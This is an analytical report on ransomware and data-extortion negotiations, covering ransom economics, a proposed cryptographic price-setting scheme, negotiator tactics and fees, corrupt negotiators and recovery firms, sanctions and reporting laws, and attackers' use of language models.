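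Seventeen of the 481 organisations suffered more than one ransomware attack. None of them had paid in the first attack and then been hit again within a year. Two were reinfected within days because they restored their backups before cleaning their systems.

A group's record is a useful but imperfect guide. Coveware describes a case from January 2020 involving Dharma, a type of ransomware with a fairly reliable record. The attackers vanished for several weeks, then returned and blamed a virus that had sickened their whole team. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse at the time, but it had reason to think the group was Chinese and now considers an early outbreak of COVID-19 quite likely.

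### Paying for silence

In data-only extortion, the value of the attacker's promise not to publish depends on how much the firm believes paying would lower the chance of publication, and the firm may never find out whether it was right. Suppose publication would cost a firm $2 million and is 80% likely if the firm refuses to pay. If the firm believes paying would reduce the chance to 30%, the promise is worth up to $1 million. If it believes the chance would still be 60%, the promise is worth up to $400,000.

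When systems aren't locked, the firm isn't losing $100,000 a day, so attackers have to create urgency with countdowns and threats. Zhang and colleagues find that when losses don't grow with time, two very patient sides who know each other's limits split the difference. SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026) describes a long negotiation over stolen data. Kairos copied more than 1.6 million files from a small county government in 2025, demanded $3 million, and accepted $1 million after 28 days.

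According to Coveware, the advisers who recommended paying LockBit had seen that attackers rarely published data after a payment. That was a reasonable reading of the cases so far, but it didn't show that the attackers had deleted the files. A group that keeps the files but doesn't publish them has done part of what the victim paid for, but the victim remains at risk for as long as the copies exist.

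The copies are a risk even if the group means to delete them. In the Klue case, the original attackers, a group called Icarus, told the company they were deleting its customers' data. But a second group also had access to the data, which Icarus blamed on a mistake by one of its operators, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. The second group listed what it said were 195 affected customers and demanded money from them. It also alleged that Klue had paid Icarus, but reporters couldn't confirm this. If Klue did pay, Icarus could no longer ensure that all copies were deleted.

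In October 2026, somebody published the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that targets law firms. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes a firm whose executives had authorised $1 million. The firm was willing to pay despite having good reason to distrust the gang. It asked for proof that the gang would destroy every copy of the stolen data, citing LockBit's broken promises. In another negotiation, the gang mocked an offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". Later entries record $500,000, then $3.5 million, and finally a $6 million contract, which the gang marked as "gold", its label for the last stage of a sale.

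About 50 organisations appear in the leaked records, and the gang claims roughly $200 million in settlements. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts the total at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of $7.7 million each. Chainalysis linked some payment addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group but would not vouch for the total, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate, even to each other. Still, the average is similar to the size of the few very large payments that must have raised Coveware's second-quarter mean.

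The leak named several firms that, according to Coveware, had paid to keep their break-ins secret. The gang may have meant to keep quiet, but its own sales records exposed them. Coveware adds that paying rarely removes a victim's legal duty to tell regulators and the people whose data the attackers took, so others often know about the break-in anyway. That lowers the victim's reservation price further and probably helps explain why so few of Coveware's data-only clients pay.

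### Could a program set the price?

Much of the time and effort in a negotiation comes from each side hiding its limit. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the haggling with a joint calculation, in which each side enters its limit and a program returns a price, or zero if there is no deal.

The calculation is partly random. Both sides agree beforehand on a fraction of at most one half, say a quarter. With a probability that depends on this fraction (two thirds here), the program offers the attacker a quarter of the victim's limit. Otherwise it offers the whole limit. For the invented company, the offer is $245,000 two times in three and $980,000 one time in three, which averages $490,000. If the offer meets the attacker's limit, it becomes the price. If it doesn't, but the attacker's limit is still below the victim's, the program holds a second lottery. One time in four the victim pays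 its full limit, and otherwise it pays nothing, but the attacker must hand over the key either way. Whenever the attacker's limit is below the victim's, the victim pays half its limit on average.

The program keeps the inputs private with a technique called a garbled circuit. The victim's computer turns the calculation into a network of logic gates and scrambles every value that can pass through it. The attacker's computer obtains a scrambled version of its own number without revealing the number to the victim. It then runs the network and can unscramble only the result. Both sides supply random digits that the program combines, so neither can rig the lottery. Further checks catch anyone who tampers with the calculation. The researchers' longest run took about 52 milliseconds with both parties' programs on one ordinary computer.

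The scheme's weaknesses are in the bargaining, not the cryptography. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that each side does best by entering its true limit, but the part about the attacker fails under their own payoff formula. Suppose the attacker's true limit is $600,000 and the victim's is $980,000. An honest attacker would receive $490,000 on average for a key it would not willingly sell for less than $600,000, so it would do better to enter a number above $980,000 and get no deal. The attacker can't see the victim's limit, but it can still gain by exaggerating its own. If it thinks every victim limit from zero to some maximum is equally likely, its best entry is twice its true limit. Deals would then happen only when the attacker's true limit was at most half the victim's, the same restriction that Zhang and colleagues criticise in an earlier scheme. The problem is minor if attackers would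 accept almost anything, but serious if they have a high limit to protect their reputation.

From the price, the attacker can also infer much of what the cryptography hides. Any price above zero is either the victim's whole limit or the agreed fraction of it, so the attacker can narrow the limit to at most two figures. That would help an attacker planning a second demand.

The calculation cannot force the attacker to release the key, and the attacker has the least reason to do so when the lottery sets the price at zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party such as an insurer could handle the exchange. Alternatively, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, could hold the ransom until the victim had verified the key. The guarantee of honest entries also depends on the assumptions that the victim suffers no lasting reputational damage or legal costs,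 and that each side believes the other's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a known range. Victims of data-only extortion would gain least from the scheme, because a smart contract cannot check that an attacker has deleted its copies of the data.

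## What do professional negotiators do, and whose interests do they serve?

Before saying much about price, a professional negotiator takes control of the conversation, works out who the attackers are, agrees limits with the client, tests the attackers' claims and stalls for time. Some negotiations end there because the client has found that it doesn't need to pay.

### Before the first message

A ransom note often contains a web address and a code for that victim, and anyone who has them can join the negotiation chat. The negotiator therefore gathers every copy of the note and makes sure only one person replies. *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* (Krebs, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which this went wrong. A small accounting firm hit by LockBit paid a fee to a recovery company called RansomwareHelp, then contacted Paul Ihme, co-founder of the security firm Soteria. A review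 of the victim's network found one surviving copy of the note, and the chat it led to showed that somebody had already been negotiating for several days. LockBit, soon dealing with two negotiators and tired of waiting, threatened to raise its price by $100,000 for each further day.

The client and the negotiator also need a channel the attackers can't monitor, such as phones or new accounts, because the attackers may still have access to the company's email.

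Next, the negotiator identifies the group, usually from the wording of the note, the chat site and the names the malware gives to locked files. Earlier cases show whether the group's decryptors work, how much it tends to lower its demands and whether it has demanded a second payment, though lone attackers often have no such record. The negotiator also has to find out whether sanctions forbid paying the group.

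The client then sets the negotiator's mandate by deciding what it wants to buy, the most it will pay and who must approve each offer. A negotiator who agreed a price alone would be making a decision that belongs to the client's executives.

### Proof and time

Negotiators ask for proof early because the answers are useful whether or not the client pays. A list of stolen files helps lawyers work out whom the company must notify. The victim in the 2026 Akira chat obtained test files and an answer about the decryptor's speed, both of which help engineers compare decryption with restoring from backups.

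The publisher's listing for *Cyber Extortion Strategic Response*, a book by the Canadian negotiator Edward Dubrovsky, also says that talking to criminals doesn't commit anyone to paying them, and that talks can serve for "testing claims, gathering information, creating time". *FBI Arrests Founder of Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the listing in its coverage of Dubrovsky's October 2026 arrest on extortion charges. The distinction between talking and paying is sound whatever the outcome of that case.

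Negotiators gain time by saying that the decision depends on others, such as a board that must meet, an insurer that wants a document or a bank that is slow. Attackers find these excuses hard to disprove, and some are true. Meanwhile, investigators try to work out how the attackers got in, and engineers test the backups. Attackers respond to the delay by setting countdowns, raising the ransom or posting on their leak site.

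Whether stalling helps a client depends on what the client loses by waiting. For the invented company in the previous section, which had no good backups, each day of talks reduced the decryptor's expected value by $90,000. A negotiator who spent five days winning a $300,000 discount would leave the company $150,000 worse off than if it had paid the first price at once. In data-only extortion, by contrast, a few extra days cost little.

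### Haggling

Negotiators often plead limited means, and their story has to fit any financial documents the attackers have stolen. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* quotes a 2023 plea for a hospitality company. The negotiator wrote that the company was losing money, that its loans were about to renew at double the interest, and that $1 million was "a very serious offer". The plea was good because its reasons were specific and would be hard to check. The attackers answered "we know how much you can pay" and told the company to contact its insurer. They were well informed because the negotiator, Angelo Martino, was secretly working with them.

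Negotiators can also signal that they are near their limit by making each concession smaller than the last. In the 2025 Akira chat, the criminals did this better than the victim. Akira cut its price for deletion and silence by $60,000, then $40,000, then $20,000, and stopped at $200,000. The victim raised its offer by $60,000, $60,000 and $5,000, which suggested a limit near $160,000, but then raised it by $20,000 twice, showing Akira that the limit had been a bluff.

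Once the two sides agree a price, the negotiator gets the terms in writing, including that the price covers every server. Written terms might have helped the organisation that paid €10,000 and was then told it covered only one machine. A payment agent then buys the cryptocurrency, checks the recipient, sends a small test payment and transfers the rest.

If the client decides not to pay, the negotiator can tell the attackers or stop replying. Silence may delay publication of the stolen data for a few days, since the attackers can still hope for a deal.

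### What each kind of fee rewards

Negotiation firms say little in public about their prices, and DigitalMint, Martino's employer, told CyberScoop that it could not discuss its fee arrangements. The incentives are easier to work out than the prices. Suppose an attacker demands $1,000,000, and a negotiator can either settle quickly at $600,000 or work longer for a better result. The rates below are invented:

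| Outcome | Flat fee of $15,000 | $400 an hour | 10% of the saving | 5% of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays $600,000 after 10 hours' work | $15,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Client pays $400,000 after 40 hours' work | $15,000 | $16,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Client pays nothing after 40 hours' work | $15,000 | $16,000 | $0 or $100,000 | $0 |

A fee set as a percentage of the ransom is the worst kind for the client. At 5%, a negotiator who works four times as long to save the client $200,000 earns $10,000 less, and earns nothing if the client refuses to pay. This kind of fee can arise without anyone planning it, because some negotiators also handle the payment, and firms that buy cryptocurrency for clients commonly charge a percentage.

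A fee based on a share of the saving depends on an opening demand that the attackers made up. If they had opened at $2,000,000 and still settled at $600,000, the fee would have been $140,000 instead of $40,000. The fee also doesn't reflect the days lost to the outage. And if the contract doesn't count a refusal to pay as a saving, which would explain the $0 in the table, the negotiator earns a fee only when the client pays the ransom.

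Hourly rates reward long talks, and a flat fee rewards finishing quickly, perhaps by accepting a price that further negotiation would have lowered. These problems are milder because neither fee grows with the ransom. A firm that wants more clients also has a reputation to protect.

Any of these fees gives a firm a reason to recommend negotiating. Krebs (2026) reports in *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* that Dubrovsky's book advised victims to always engage with the hackers. That may be good advice for many victims, but a victim with sound backups and no stolen data may gain little from engaging.

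### Client, insurer and lawyer

The client wants the lowest total cost, counting the outage, the ransom, lawsuits and lost customers. Its executives may also want to keep the attack quiet, and may care about secrecy more than the company's owners do.

The insurer wants the smallest claim, which often suits the client too until the losses approach the policy limit. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 million for outages and ransoms together, and the outage has already cost $700,000. The insurer will pay at most another $300,000, so it has no financial reason to care whether the ransom is $300,000 or $900,000. The client pays the difference. The conflict reverses when criminals threaten to publish stolen data, because a client may be willing to spend the insurer's money on a promise of silence that it would not buy with its own.

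Lawyers want to limit what opponents can use in court. Woods and colleagues found that lawyers often advise incident responders not to produce formal reports, and that they restrict who sees the documents that exist. This may protect the client in a lawsuit, but it also leaves the client less material for judging its advisers' work.

A negotiator who has to choose between the victim and the insurer has a commercial reason to favour the insurer. Most victims will hire a negotiator once, if ever, whereas an insurer can send a firm a steady flow of cases or drop it from the approved list. Woods and colleagues also found that insurers send the work to a small number of firms and push fees down. Lower fees save insurers money but may tempt firms to spend less time on each case.

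### Negotiators who worked for the attackers

In July 2026 a US court sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, he began conspiring in April 2023 with the operators of BlackCat, a ransomware group also known as ALPHV. DigitalMint had assigned him to negotiate for five of its clients, and BlackCat's attackers paid him for confidential information about all five.

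The information included the clients' insurance policy limits and their internal negotiating positions, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026). Martino also coached the attackers. In one message quoted in his plea agreement, he reported that the client's insurer was approving only small sums so far. He told a BlackCat affiliate to "Keep denying our offers" and promised to pass on the client's maximum once he learned it.

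All five clients paid, between April and September 2023:

| Client | Ransom paid |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Nearly $26.8 million |
| Financial services company | Nearly $25.7 million |
| Hospitality company | Almost $16.5 million |
| Unnamed client | $6.1 million |
| Unnamed client | $213,000 |

The total of $75.3 million is equal to about 7% of all the ransomware payments that FinCEN counted for 2023.

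The Justice Department says that the leaks maximised the ransoms, but its announcements include no estimate of what the clients would have paid otherwise. The hospitality company paid $16.5 million after offering $1 million, but that offer was an early bid, and an honest negotiator would probably have had to raise it too. Martino must therefore have added less than the $15.5 million difference, possibly much less. The increase was still probably large, because an attacker who knows the client's limit doesn't have to guess it, as attackers do in the model by Ryan and colleagues, and can reject any lower offer with little risk.

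Martino also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at a different firm, Sygnia. In 2023, the three men used BlackCat's ransomware against five more US companies. One, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million, and the other four paid nothing. Martin and Goldberg each received a 48-month prison sentence.

Prosecutors called Martino's conduct an abuse of a "fiduciary-like relationship". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law put another person's interests first.

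DigitalMint says it knew nothing of the scheme and that it dismissed Martino as soon as the Justice Department told it about the investigation in April 2025. That was about 19 months after the last of the five ransoms.

Prosecutors charged Dubrovsky, a former executive of the negotiation firm Cypfer, with conspiring to extort money by threatening to expose confidential information (Otto, 2026, *Canadian cybersecurity executive arrested in federal extortion case*). The arrest came during the investigation of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group that had hacked the FBI, and most of the court file is sealed. Anonymous sources told Krebs that investigators also suspect at least one executive at an American consulting firm of helping to run the group's extortion site. As of 19 October, prosecutors had charged nobody at that firm. No court has ruled on any of these accusations.

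### Recovery firms that secretly paid

Some companies have promised victims that they could unlock files without paying a ransom, then allegedly paid it and billed the victims for technical work. ProPublica reported in 2019 that MonsterCloud, a Florida company, was doing this (Dudley, 2026, *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*). A security researcher had infected his own device and asked MonsterCloud for help. The company said it could decrypt the files and immediately offered to pay the "attacker", who was the researcher himself.

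MonsterCloud's owner, Zohar Pinhasi, denied lying to clients and said his methods were a trade secret. But John Pistole, a former FBI deputy director whom Pinhasi paid as a spokesman, told ProPublica that paying ransoms "was the business model" (Greig, 2026, *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers*).

Seven years later, prosecutors charged Pinhasi with wire fraud. The indictment alleges that he billed clients more than $19 million and paid attackers more than $8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026). In August 2023, he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and billed the client about $150,000.

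The accusations against RansomwareHelp are similar. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted its co-founder, Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, for wire fraud after an FBI sting in which agents played both the victim and the attackers. He has not been convicted. The indictment, as Krebs summarises it, describes these events:

1. The "victim" said that it did not want to pay a ransom, and RansomwareHelp replied that it never negotiated with attackers or paid them.
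2. Palacio contacted the "attackers", who asked for 0.2 bitcoin, then worth around $13,000.
3. Within 48 hours, Palacio told the victim that decryption would cost $13,260, on top of a $2,750 diagnostic fee.
4. The next day, Palacio asked the attackers to accept $4,000, and they settled at around $6,000.

On these figures, RansomwareHelp based the client's bill on the attackers' first price and kept the whole discount without the client's knowledge. The client would have paid $16,010, of which about $10,000 would have gone to RansomwareHelp.

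Clients in such schemes lose more than the markup. A company that has decided on principle not to fund criminals ends up funding them. Because it doesn't know that anyone is talking to the attackers, it can't check whether the payment was legal or ask them what they took. Ihme believes RansomwareHelp insisted on remote access to the accounting firm's network partly so it could delete the ransom notes and keep the client out of the chat.

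### Safeguards

When one company negotiates and another pays, as in the arrangement described to Woods and colleagues, secret markups are much harder because the client can see how much money went to the attackers. The firm advising on the price also earns nothing from a larger transfer. DigitalMint did both jobs, according to Bitdefender, but splitting them would not have exposed Martino, whose extra money came from the attackers.

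Clients can also keep their own copy of the ransom note and read the chat as it happens, which is how the accounting firm's advisers discovered RansomwareHelp's secret talks. Open logs would have done little against Martino, because he advised BlackCat through a separate channel that neither DigitalMint nor the hospitality company could see. Both could read the chat in which he claimed the company was short of money, and it looked like ordinary bargaining. Lawyers may also resist full logs, since an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain them.

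Flat or hourly fees don't depend on the ransom, so they remove an honest negotiator's reason to favour a high one. They would hardly deter somebody taking a share of a $26.8 million payment. Background checks have limits too. DigitalMint used them, but according to court records Martino was already involved in crime when the firm hired him in 2022.

Clients could do more to limit what a negotiator knows. Martino promised to report the maximum once he found it out, which suggests he didn't know it yet. A client that approves one offer at a time, and keeps its maximum and its insurance policy to itself, gives a corrupt negotiator less to sell. But this would make it harder for an honest negotiator to plan a series of shrinking concessions, and a corrupt one could still advise the attackers to refuse everything until the client stopped raising its offers.

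A second opinion is a simpler check. RansomwareHelp had quoted the accounting firm $438,880 to recover its files. On Ihme's advice, the firm hired an established negotiator instead and, by his account, paid half as much.

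## When do sanctions and other laws restrict payment?

Most private companies can legally pay a ransom unless the money would go to somebody under sanctions, which are government orders that forbid dealings with named people, organisations or countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list of names, and it has no programme that covers all ransomware criminals. Whether a payment is legal can therefore depend on who receives it, and the payer often doesn't know who that is.

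### Liability without knowledge

OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) is the Treasury's main statement on ransoms. It explains the law but has no legal force of its own. Americans may not deal, directly or indirectly, with anyone on OFAC's list or with embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Civil liability can be strict, so OFAC can fine a payer who neither knew nor had reason to know that the recipient was under sanctions, but criminal charges require a wilful violation.

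Anyone who helps with the payment can be liable, including insurers, incident-response firms and the companies that move the money. Foreigners are liable too if they cause an American to break sanctions. If a French manufacturer paid a sanctioned group through an American negotiator, both companies could be in breach. In 2021 the maximum civil fine was $311,562 or twice the payment, whichever was greater, and OFAC adjusts the fixed sum for inflation.

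A victim can also lose access to its money without getting a decryptor if its bank spots a link to a sanctioned party at the last moment. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank told to pay somebody on the sanctions list should freeze the funds and report them within 10 business days.

Some lawyers think OFAC overstates its powers. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on U.S. Sanctions-Related Risks for Ransomware Payments* (2024), written by a working group of a legal research institute, notes that sanctions rest on two statutes. The Trading with the Enemy Act mostly punishes people who knew or had reasonable cause to believe that they were dealing with an enemy. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whether such knowledge is required depends on the particular order or regulation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer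 to an agency's reading of a statute.

That argument probably helps few ransomware victims. The Sedona Conference accepts that many orders under the emergency powers act have no knowledge requirement, and OFAC has been using one of those orders to list cybercriminals. The Sedona Conference also cites a cyber-sanctions rule that protects some people who had no reason to suspect a violation. That rule determines whether a transfer is legally void, and its terms don't stop OFAC from fining the payer.

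### Fines, licences and the missing cases

OFAC gives victims substantial credit for security work done before the attack, such as keeping offline backups, training staff and writing a response plan. It also gives substantial credit for making a complete report to law enforcement as soon as possible after discovering the attack, then cooperating fully. OFAC says it is more likely to respond to a victim that has done these things with a private letter than with a public fine.

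A victim can also ask OFAC for a licence to make a forbidden payment, but OFAC refuses by default. In the experience of the Sedona Conference's drafters, replies take from several months to several years, and OFAC has granted very few licences for ransoms, if any. A licence would come far too late for the invented company whose decryptor was worthless after 11 days. A victim that hasn't identified its attacker also can't tell OFAC whom it wants to pay.

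As of October 2024, the Sedona Conference knew of no reported OFAC action against a victim or a helper over a ransom payment. OFAC's public cases since then have mostly concerned other violations. It brought 14 in 2025, with a focus on "gatekeepers" such as investment funds, property companies and lawyers who had broken Russian sanctions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In 2026, the education business IMG settled for $1.72 million after contracting with people on the sanctions list. OFAC considered its failure to check their names reckless, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

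The nearest precedent for punishing a victim of extortion is a 2007 case in which the banana company Chiquita pleaded guilty to paying a Colombian paramilitary group that the United States had designated as terrorist. Chiquita agreed to a $25 million fine. Unlike Chiquita, which knew whom it was paying, a ransomware victim usually has to guess.

The lack of enforcement cases over ransom payments is hard to interpret. OFAC may be lenient with victims, or advisers may be refusing to pay anyone who appears to be on a sanctions list. Some illegal payments have presumably gone undetected, and OFAC may have closed other cases with private letters.

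### Working out who is asking for the money

The negotiator's first identification of the attackers, based on the ransom note and the chat site, needs further checks before anyone pays. Analysts study the encryption program's code and can run the program on an isolated machine. They also compare the attackers' internet addresses, tools and method of copying data with those in earlier cases, and ask the police about similar attacks.

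Attackers usually give their cryptocurrency address last, after the two sides have agreed a price. Investigators can check it against the addresses on OFAC's list and trace any earlier transactions. But most attackers create a new address for each victim, and the Sedona Conference calls the basic check "largely feckless". Some responders ask the attackers who they are. Others prefer not to know because they mistakenly believe that ignorance is a defence.

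Even a good technical match may not identify who gets the money. OFAC listed the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019. Its members then used a series of programs with different names, and in 2022 the security firm Mandiant reported that attackers tied to Evil Corp were using LockBit's ransomware. A victim who correctly identified LockBit, which was not on the list at the time, could still have been paying Evil Corp.

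The opposite mistake is also possible, since an unlisted affiliate may pass money to a listed administrator. In May 2024 OFAC listed Dmitry Khoroshev, whom US prosecutors identify as LockBit's administrator. LockBit's affiliates had to send the administrator 20% of the ransom before he released a decryptor, so anyone who bought one on those terms would have been paying Khoroshev indirectly.

New groups have no past record to check against. GuidePoint Security began tracking 25 new groups in the second quarter of 2026 and found 91 active groups in total. When a group dissolves, its affiliates tend to join others, so a group with a new name may include people already known from earlier groups.

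Governments have also begun to sanction the attackers' suppliers. In July 2026 OFAC sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold ransomware groups a way to hide where their attacks came from, and a Belarusian who sold tools for disguising malware, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. A ransom paid to one of their customers is probably legal if no sanctioned party has an interest in it, but it would be illegal if the attacker had promised the supplier a share.

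Sanctions affect attackers even when no one is fined. The Sedona Conference describes a group that announced it was moving its servers to Iran. At least one response firm immediately banned payments to the group, which promptly dropped the plan. GuidePoint says sanctions significantly limit what LockBit can earn from American victims, although the group still accounted for about 5% of the victims listed in the second quarter.

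Attributing an attack to a state can also leave the victim without insurance coverage for it. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required certain cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, according to *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions*, an article on the legal-technology trade site ComplexDiscovery. A government's formal attribution can be evidence in a dispute over such an exclusion. The insurer may gain from a finding that a state was behind the attack, so the victim has reason to use its own analyst.

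### When attackers write fluent English

Investigators used to treat clumsy English as a weak clue to an attacker's origin, and even text from Google Translate left such clues. GuidePoint Security reports that language models now reduce or remove them, which makes the firm less confident in its attributions. GuidePoint bases this on its own cases and doesn't count how often the change has left an attacker unidentified.

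Losing language as a clue probably matters little when attackers have encrypted files. The Sedona Conference's list of things to check covers the note, the malware and the infrastructure, but doesn't mention language. Clumsy English also points to a region at best, and many Russian-speaking groups are on sanctions lists while many others are not. Language matters more in data-only extortion by a lone attacker, where there is no encryption program to study. It also matters when the suspected attacker is in North Korea or Iran, because payments there can be illegal even if the recipient isn't on a sanctions list.

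Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that the attacker is a listed group, and that this group is three times as likely as the other suspects to make certain mistakes in English. Seeing those mistakes would raise their estimate to 25%. If every suspect uses a language model that removes the mistakes, the estimate stays at 10%, even when the listed group is responsible.

### British and European sanctions

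A company that complies with American law may still break British or European law. ComplexDiscovery notes that Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation can fine a payer without proving that it knew or suspected it was breaking sanctions. The EU's 2019 regulation on cyber sanctions, by contrast, protects people who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules.

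On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU imposed cyber sanctions in parallel for the first time. Britain named 24 targets, including Russian military intelligence officers and people behind the password-stealing program Lumma Stealer, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Ten of the 24 work for the media company Rybar, which Britain accuses of spreading Russian propaganda, and have no evident link to ransoms. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) gave the EU's cyber listings legal effect.

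Two of the EU's sanctions listings matter most to ransomware victims. One is Media Land, a hosting company that supported the operations of LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta, according to the Council of the EU. The other is Vitaly Kovalev, listed for his alleged part in developing the Trickbot and Conti malware, as InternetUA reported in *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026).

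EU citizens and companies may not make funds available, even indirectly, to parties on the EU's sanctions list, according to EconoTimes' *EU Sanctions Moscow Political Technology Firm and Pro-Russian Hacker Group* (2026). The EU first listed criminals who use ransomware against essential services in June 2024, in a decision reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Cyber-attacks*. In November 2026 it listed another organisation for attacks on government bodies, critical infrastructure and private companies, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

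A government can publicly blame a group for an attack without adding it to a sanctions list. In July, Britain and the EU blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's energy system. Uren (2026) notes in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* that neither put any FSB officials on its list. A payer has to check the actual lists, and check them again just before paying, because names can be added during a negotiation.

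### Bans on payment and duties to report

Britain has planned to go further and ban some victims from paying a ransom to anyone. Central government departments already could not pay. In July 2025, the Home Office said it would extend that ban to the rest of the public sector, including local councils and the health service, and to operators of critical national infrastructure. Any other victim would have to notify the government before paying, and officials could warn it if the money might reach a sanctioned group. The public consultation before this announcement had also proposed that victims report attacks within 72 hours. These plans needed new legislation, so they bind victims only once an Act and its regulations take effect. Ministers hope that criminals will stop attacking organisations that cannot pay, but it is disputed whether they would.

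Australia lets victims pay ransoms, but many must report the payment. Since 30 May 2025, the Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, to report a ransom payment to the government within 72 hours. This includes payments someone else makes on the victim's behalf. The report must state the amount and describe the victim's communications with the attackers.

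The United States passed a similar law for critical infrastructure in 2022. It requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026. Separately, firms that process ransom payments may have to file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN.

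Britain's plan would involve officials before the victim pays, when a warning about the attacker could still prevent an illegal payment. Reports filed after payment help investigators and future victims, but come too late to help the victim who files them.

Some American states ban payments by public bodies. Florida forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand, including a demand for payment in exchange for not publishing data. A Florida county could not lawfully make a payment like the $1 million that Kairos collected from a county government. North Carolina also forbids its agencies and local governments from communicating with attackers who have encrypted their data and demanded a ransom, so they can't even stall for time. The North Carolina law covers attackers who offer to decrypt data, so it seems to leave out data-only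 extortion.

### A payment that might be illegal

Suppose the invented company from earlier has agreed to pay $620,000 for a decryptor that is worth $890,000 to it. Its analysts estimate a 60% chance that the attacker is an unlisted group, a 10% chance that it is a listed one, and a 30% chance that it is one they can't identify.

The chance of an illegal payment is therefore at least 10%, rising to 40% if every unidentified suspect is listed. If one in seven of them is listed, the same proportion as among the identified suspects, the chance is about 14%. All these figures would be higher if a listed affiliate were working inside the unlisted group.

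The maximum fine would be twice the payment, or $1,240,000. The deal is worth $270,000 to the company, so paying would make financial sense if the chance of a violation were below about 22%, even if OFAC always imposed the maximum. OFAC appears to fine ransom payers rarely, if ever, which strengthens the financial case for paying. But the company can't safely treat the fine as just another expense, because minutes showing that directors suspected a listed group and paid anyway could support a finding of recklessness, or help prosecutors argue that the violation was wilful.

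The firms that help the company pay have much less reason to take the risk. A payment firm charging 5% would earn $31,000 while risking the same $1,240,000 fine, so on the same assumption it should refuse once the chance of a fine passes 2.5%. The company may therefore find nobody to send the money, even if its directors are willing to pay.

Further analysis could settle the matter in either direction. Suppose an expert looks for a particular piece of code in the encryption program. The code appears in 80% of the unlisted group's attacks, 10% of the listed group's and 20% of everyone else's:

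| Result | Unlisted group | Listed group | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Code found | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Code absent | 27% | 20% | 53% |

Real analysts seldom have such exact frequencies. The Sedona Conference considers the legal risk impossible to quantify, so it grades the risk in words. In its closest example, a software company's consultant thinks the malware probably belongs to no known group, the company skips cryptocurrency tracing to save money, and the FBI shows little interest. It rates that payment as medium risk. It rates the risk as high when a dentist's office pays a self-declared North Korean group without consulting anyone.

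The company with the 60% estimate would probably also fall in the middle, and a call to the FBI and the code test could lower its risk. Neither needs to delay the deal if the work begins on the first day, while the negotiator is still talking. Each adviser then has a separate decision to make and record:

| Who | What they must decide | What they should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | How strong the match is, and which test could change it | The evidence for and against each suspect, with dates |
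| Negotiator | Whether the firm's own rules allow it to continue | The full chat, including anything the attackers say about who they are |
| Lawyer | Which countries' sanctions, bans and reporting duties apply | The lists checked, the date of each check and the reports to the authorities |
| Insurer | Whether it can lawfully reimburse the payment, and whether an exclusion applies | The victim's sanctions statement and the policy wording |
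| Payment firm | Whether to send the money | Checks on the address before the test payment and again before the main one |
| Company's directors | Whether the need for a decryptor justifies the remaining risk | Their reasons, the alternatives and the name of whoever approved the payment |

These records can't make an illegal payment legal, but they help the company earn credit from OFAC for cooperating. Keeping them conflicts with lawyers' habit, described by Woods and colleagues, of telling responders to write as little as possible. The company's lawyer should decide at the start which facts will go to the FBI. Having an AI agent make the payment would not remove anyone's liability, because strict liability doesn't depend on what the payer knew.

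The negotiator can also ask for the payment address before agreeing on a price. Attackers may refuse, but an address with past transactions could reveal a sanctioned recipient while the company still has time to restore its systems another way.

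## How do attackers use AI in negotiations?

A negotiator who asks the attackers for a test file may now get a reply from a chatbot. Extortion groups also use language models to work out what stolen files are worth and to write legal threats.

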